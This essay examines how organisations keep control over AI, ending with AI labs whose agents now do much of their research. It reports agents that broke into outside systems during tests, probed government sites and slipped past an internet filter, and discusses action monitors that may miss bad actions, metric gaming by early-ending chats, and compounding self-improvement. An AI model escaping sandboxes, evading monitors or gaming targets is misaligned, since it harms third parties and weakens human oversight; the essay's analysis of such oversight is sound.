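Researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025, using AI models to sort them so that nobody had to read private chats. They looked for three risks: the AI could give the user false beliefs, the user could leave moral judgements to it, or the user could let it take over personal decisions and actions, such as what to write to a partner. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate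 or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. About one conversation in 2,100 showed someone adopting a false belief, and about one in 5,600 showed someone acting against their values, such as a user who sent a message the AI had written and then said "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of harm from leaving moral judgements to the AI. They think the true rates are probably higher, because they saw one conversation at a time and people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

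They found that most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so these users saw nothing to reverse. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risk. An organisation that relied on satisfaction scores to warn it about its AI could therefore get good scores from the people it should worry about.

None of these studies measured leaders, whose skills would be harder to test. Budzyń and colleagues needed 1,443 examinations to detect a 6-point drop. A board that adopts a new strategy every five years would make 20 such decisions in a century.

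### Delegating in steps

An organisation could give AI responsibility in steps and withdraw it at the first step where the AI does worse than what it replaced. An insurer might let AI sort claims, then settle small ones, and finally write the rules for settling them. This is better than handing over everything at once, because an early failure does less harm and people are still around to take over.

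But the rule would reject good systems if applied literally. An AI exactly as good as the staff it replaces will look worse in about half of comparisons by chance, so it has only about a 3% chance of getting through five steps. The insurer could instead withdraw the AI only if errors rose by more than one percentage point. However, if it compared each step with the one before, errors could rise from 5% to 10% over five steps without breaking the rule. The insurer therefore needs to compare every step with how people performed before the first one.

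The Polish study shows why that old record matters. In the months after doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so the AI seemed to help. Before then, the same doctors had found them in 28.4%. The earlier patients may have been different, so neither comparison is perfect, but an organisation that kept only the newer figures would not see that detection had fallen.

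Delay is a more serious obstacle for strategic goals. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators as one way sensing can fail. Suppose a company gives AI more responsibility every six months, but needs three years to tell whether a strategic decision was good. By the time it can judge the first step, it will have taken six more. It could wait three years between steps, but five steps would then take 15 years, and few companies would wait that long if their rivals didn't.

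Stepwise delegation is therefore a good rule for operational work but a weak one for strategy. If a company can't judge one step before taking the next, it won't know when to take work back from the AI, even if it sincerely intends to.

### What an organisation has to keep

Withdrawing the AI also requires people who can take over, so they have to keep doing some of the work. An insurer might send a random tenth of its claims to human staff without showing them the AI's answer. This would keep staff in practice and let the insurer compare them with the AI on the same mix of claims. Sending them only the hardest claims would make better use of their time, but they would get out of practice with ordinary ones, and their error rate would look unfairly high.

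The insurer also needs records of why people made their decisions. A new employee can't learn from a list of approved and rejected claims which exceptions the insurer allowed or what went wrong when it tried a stricter rule. Staff need to be able to read these records without the AI, and the contract with the AI's supplier should let the insurer take its data elsewhere.

Finally, the organisation should rehearse working without the AI, as hospitals do for computer failures. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and finds in a rehearsal that its staff can settle 300. An outage of ten working days would leave 7,000 claims waiting. The managers could then hire more people, decide which claims to settle first, or knowingly accept the risk. A rehearsal would also show whether anyone present has the authority to switch the system off.

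All of this costs money even in years when the AI works well, so managers under pressure will be tempted to cut it. An organisation that counts the whole saving from AI in its budget has probably left no money for the fallback. Like the welfare departments, it may then be unable to afford to admit a mistake.

### Control at Klarna

Klarna kept the ability to set goals, since the assistant answered customers and didn't decide what the company was for.

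Its cycle of sensing, deciding and acting could work quickly because every chat produced a result the same day. The weak point was customers who gave up without complaining.

Klarna's AI assistant added capacity, particularly at night and in less common languages. The company's ability to manage without the assistant depended on how many experienced human agents it kept.

Whether the assistant's goals matched the company's depended on what Klarna rewarded. Customers want quick, correct answers, but an assistant judged only on resolution time can also meet its target by ending conversations early.

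## AI laboratories that let AI lead their research

At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI systems now do much of the work that goes into the next generation of AI, unlike Klarna's assistant, which answered customers but didn't help build its replacement.

A fault in a model used this way could pass to its successors. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic has told investors that Claude runs experiments, generates training data, reviews code and automates safety audits. Suppose a model is slightly biased toward answers that sound thorough over answers that are correct. If it picks the training examples for the next model, that model may learn the same bias, and if the first model also writes the tests, they may reward that bias. A research lab has no measure as simple as the bank balance of Anthropic's office shop, which anyone could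 read, and the people in charge may understand less of each step because they did less of it themselves.

The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Neither company claims to have reached it.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

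Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the ratings may reflect any misconceptions Claude has about its work. The word "leads" can also suggest more authority than the definition gives, because a person still chooses the task at AL4. The index counts work but doesn't measure how much each piece matters. A researcher who spends a minute choosing between two experiments may affect the result more than an agent that spends a day running one.

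About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In a sample of more than a billion decisions, it blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. The system also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person, or one flagged transcript in 2,000.

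A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad actions. Anthropic could find out by planting bad actions and checking whether the monitor catches them, much as airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Its staff couldn't read 100,000 transcripts a week, so they depend on AI to choose which 50 to read.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

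OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Agents succeeded more often than in January, but people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

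OpenAI writes that people "still set our research priorities", judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. As evidence, it reports that very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a plan can be very short. An agent could write 50,000 words of code and one sentence recommending which result to follow up, and that sentence would barely change OpenAI's figures.

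The same difficulty came up with AI on company boards, where an adviser could influence strategy by choosing which options to present. If agents run and summarise the experiments, researchers will set their next priorities partly based on those summaries. AI may therefore have considerable influence over priorities even if OpenAI's statement about them is entirely true.

### Engineering without judgement

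Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building an advanced model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. AI has advanced much further in engineering. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, Rai reports, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. That doesn't mean 45 times as much progress, since a lab can produce a lot of code for experiments that fail.

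In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers might judge a machine's answer harshly when they had worked on the same question themselves. Both companies have released stronger models since. Still, the trial is consistent with OpenAI's description of an intern that needs someone else to decide what is worth doing. It suggests that in mid-2026 human judgement was still necessary, not just customary, which gives the people in charge some protection as long as it remains necessary.

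### Whether AI is speeding up progress

Anthropic set itself a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" its progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic judged its models to be below the threshold in its August risk report, and in September it still found no sustained doubling due to AI.

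Anthropic then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spend 11 weeks examining internal data and interview roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

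Most of this rests on an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but this estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other labs' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

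METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Its estimate that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI was much more tentative. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raised that to about 2 times.

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number in informal polls, where those using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but even if 12 is accurate for the work AI speeds up, their work as a whole could be only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that took 100 days now takes about 50, with 45 days for the unchanged part and about 5 for the rest. This is Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of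 its own code* reports that Anthropic had already run into it because human code review wouldn't speed up.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, make a decision or approve something. Without those waits, they could in principle do five times as much in a session. So human checks are now a major limit on the lab's speed, and anyone who wants to go faster has a reason to shorten them.

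### One doubling or a loop

Faster research is worrying mainly if it speeds up further research. Each model would help build a better one sooner, so people would have less and less time to check a model before it started work on the next. In one filing, Anthropic described this feedback loop to investors as both a source of compounding gains and a possible safety risk.

The loop accelerates if research speed grows faster than the work each improvement requires. Suppose each new model makes research *s* times as fast, but the next improvement takes *h* times as much work. Each step then lasts *h*/*s* times as long as the one before. If *s* is 1.25 and the work stays the same, a first step of 12 months is followed by steps of 9.6 and 7.7 months, and later steps are shorter still. If the work also grows by a quarter each time, every step takes 12 months, even as the models improve. If it grows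 by half, each step takes longer than the last.

METR's evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has sped up once or is in a compounding loop. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a line of test scores that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. A single bend would fit a one-time speedup, perhaps from coding agents becoming good enough to use all day. A compounding loop would make the line keep bending upwards, which is hard to see in only a year of scores.

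There are hints that AI's contribution to AI research is growing. METR thought that it had grown over time, but that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published estimates of the speed-up also rose within weeks, from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9. But METR's figure was higher than the previous estimate partly because it included unreleased models, so the rise may reflect better data as well as faster research.

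METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. It would be unwise for a lab to plan on superintelligence within a year or to assume that it has several years to prepare.

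### Anthropic crosses its own line

Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's amended share prospectus said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. A second amendment, on 10 November, said that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The safety document for its newest released model, dated 9 November, said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

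Both statements can be true. Judging by expected models seems the better practice because it partly avoids relying on lagging indicators, which make stepwise delegation so weak for strategy.

Crossing the line doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Rodriguez reports that by that point the company planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. These precautions would make fast research safer without slowing it.

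### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its training, and it gives its own account of that pause. Later in the year, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused other work. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the Associated Press reported OpenAI's second pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

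| Company and date | What stopped | Resumption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models meant for release | After two weeks for some work, under stronger controls; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and the riskier environments for reinforcement learning | The riskier training stopped for several weeks |
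| OpenAI, late September | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Once OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards |

All these pauses came in a year when AI agents had broken out of tests or training. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models got into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that slipped past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

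On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, its most capable model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it moved work on Astra into more secure environments. OpenAI reported that computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss.

Given those percentages, the other models must have been using about three times as much computing power as Astra. If Astra had 100 units and the others 293, Astra lost 59 and the others gained 50, so the total fell from 393 to 384, or by about 2%. OpenAI correctly concludes that computing power stays valuable under new controls and will go to other uses. Restricting one model can make that model safer, but it is a poor way to slow a company's research.

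### A pledge withdrawn and a call to slow down

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its precautions. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

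Anthropic, itself one of the competing labs, argues that a pause by one lab mostly changes which lab is in front. It has called instead for a global way to slow or pause development that everyone could verify. The argument has some force, but a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead would not bind a lab in a close race, when it is most likely to cut corners.

Some leaders asked for a slowdown anyway. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him,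 while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued, as Huang did, that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could leave if it found the accord too expensive.

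### What outside evaluators can do

Anthropic also committed to having evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. Ghaffary reports that their access to systems and data would be comparable to that of employees. METR's assessment, a separate project that began earlier, gives some idea of what such evaluators could achieve.

Outside reviewers can correct a company's account of itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating research and found it inadequately supported. METR expected at the time that Anthropic would revise its public report. In November, METR's conclusion came five days before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, although the timing can't show that one caused the other.

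AI laboratories can also see unreleased models that nobody else can. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could still claim that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The unreleased models made the acceleration visible, so a government that relied on public information would have noticed it late.

But METR couldn't show the public most of what it saw. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others a roadmap for going faster.

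The second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster research could worsen the risk that the evaluators are there to measure. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the redaction this reason justifies, since the same deletions also protect Anthropic's business. A regulator bound to secrecy could read the full evidence without publishing the recipe. At present, readers have to trust METR, which has no power to stop anything it finds alarming.

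### Two ways to read the pauses

One can read the events of 2026 as reassuring. When agents got out of control, people at both companies noticed, stopped valuable work and changed their rules. They reacted much faster than the Australian and Dutch welfare departments had, and no AI system prevented them from doing so. thezvi, who is extremely pessimistic about where the research is heading, also writes that the labs could choose to stop.

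On the other reading, the pauses show how much depends on the choices of a few competing companies. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. The companies paused in response to security failures, which embarrass a company and may expose it to lawsuits, and not in response to evidence that AI was speeding up research. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last of them in the weeks around or after Amodei's essay. Meanwhile, it told investors in its prospectus that internal use of Claude would continuously accelerate development and strengthen its leading position.

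Both readings are partly right because they concern different levels of goal. The first is convincing about operational goals, since leaders could clearly still halt a training run. The second is better supported on the strategic goal of how fast to build more capable AI. Amodei and Pachocki said they wanted the industry to slow down, but as far as outsiders can measure, Anthropic sped up.

Amodei asked for a joint slowdown, so continuing without one was consistent with what he said. But Anthropic's leaders don't control the outcome they say they want, because they can reach it only if rivals and governments join in. A lab would give stronger evidence of control if it crossed its own acceleration threshold and then reduced the total computing power it used to make models more capable, instead of moving that power to another model.

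Switching off a lab's AI agents may also become harder. A lab that did so today would lose much of its coding and some of its research, but its staff still know how to set priorities and judge results. If agents led most of the work, staff could lose those skills, and switching the agents off would also remove many of the lab's monitors and safety tests.

### Control in the AI laboratories

People at both companies can still set and change goals for individual models. They are much less able to choose the overall pace, because they believe it depends on what their competitors do.

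Monitoring is better at the AI labs than in most of these cases. Anthropic counts what its agents do, OpenAI measures how often its agents need help, and METR has checked some of the labs' claims. But AI makes many of the measurements, and the public can't examine the most important evidence. The response to the security failures worked well, but decisions and action on the acceleration itself have hardly begun.

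Research capacity has grown enormously, outpacing the capacity for supervision. Raj reports that Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety work in a sample week in July, although the company cautions that safety research often needs more thought than computing. People's attention is even scarcer, as the agents' waiting time shows.

Some of the agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so their goals did not always match those of their companies. Nobody has shown that such a fault has passed from one model to its successor. Finding out whether this happens would require tests that the earlier model did not help design.
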